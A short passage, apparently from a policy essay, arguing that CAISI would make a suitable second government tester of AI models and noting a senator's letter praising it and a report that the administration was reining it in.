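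CAISI would be a natural second tester because it has no spying mission and already publishes some of its results. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office praised CAISI's work with leading laboratories and its public findings on security flaws in Chinese models. But a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration was reining CAISI in.
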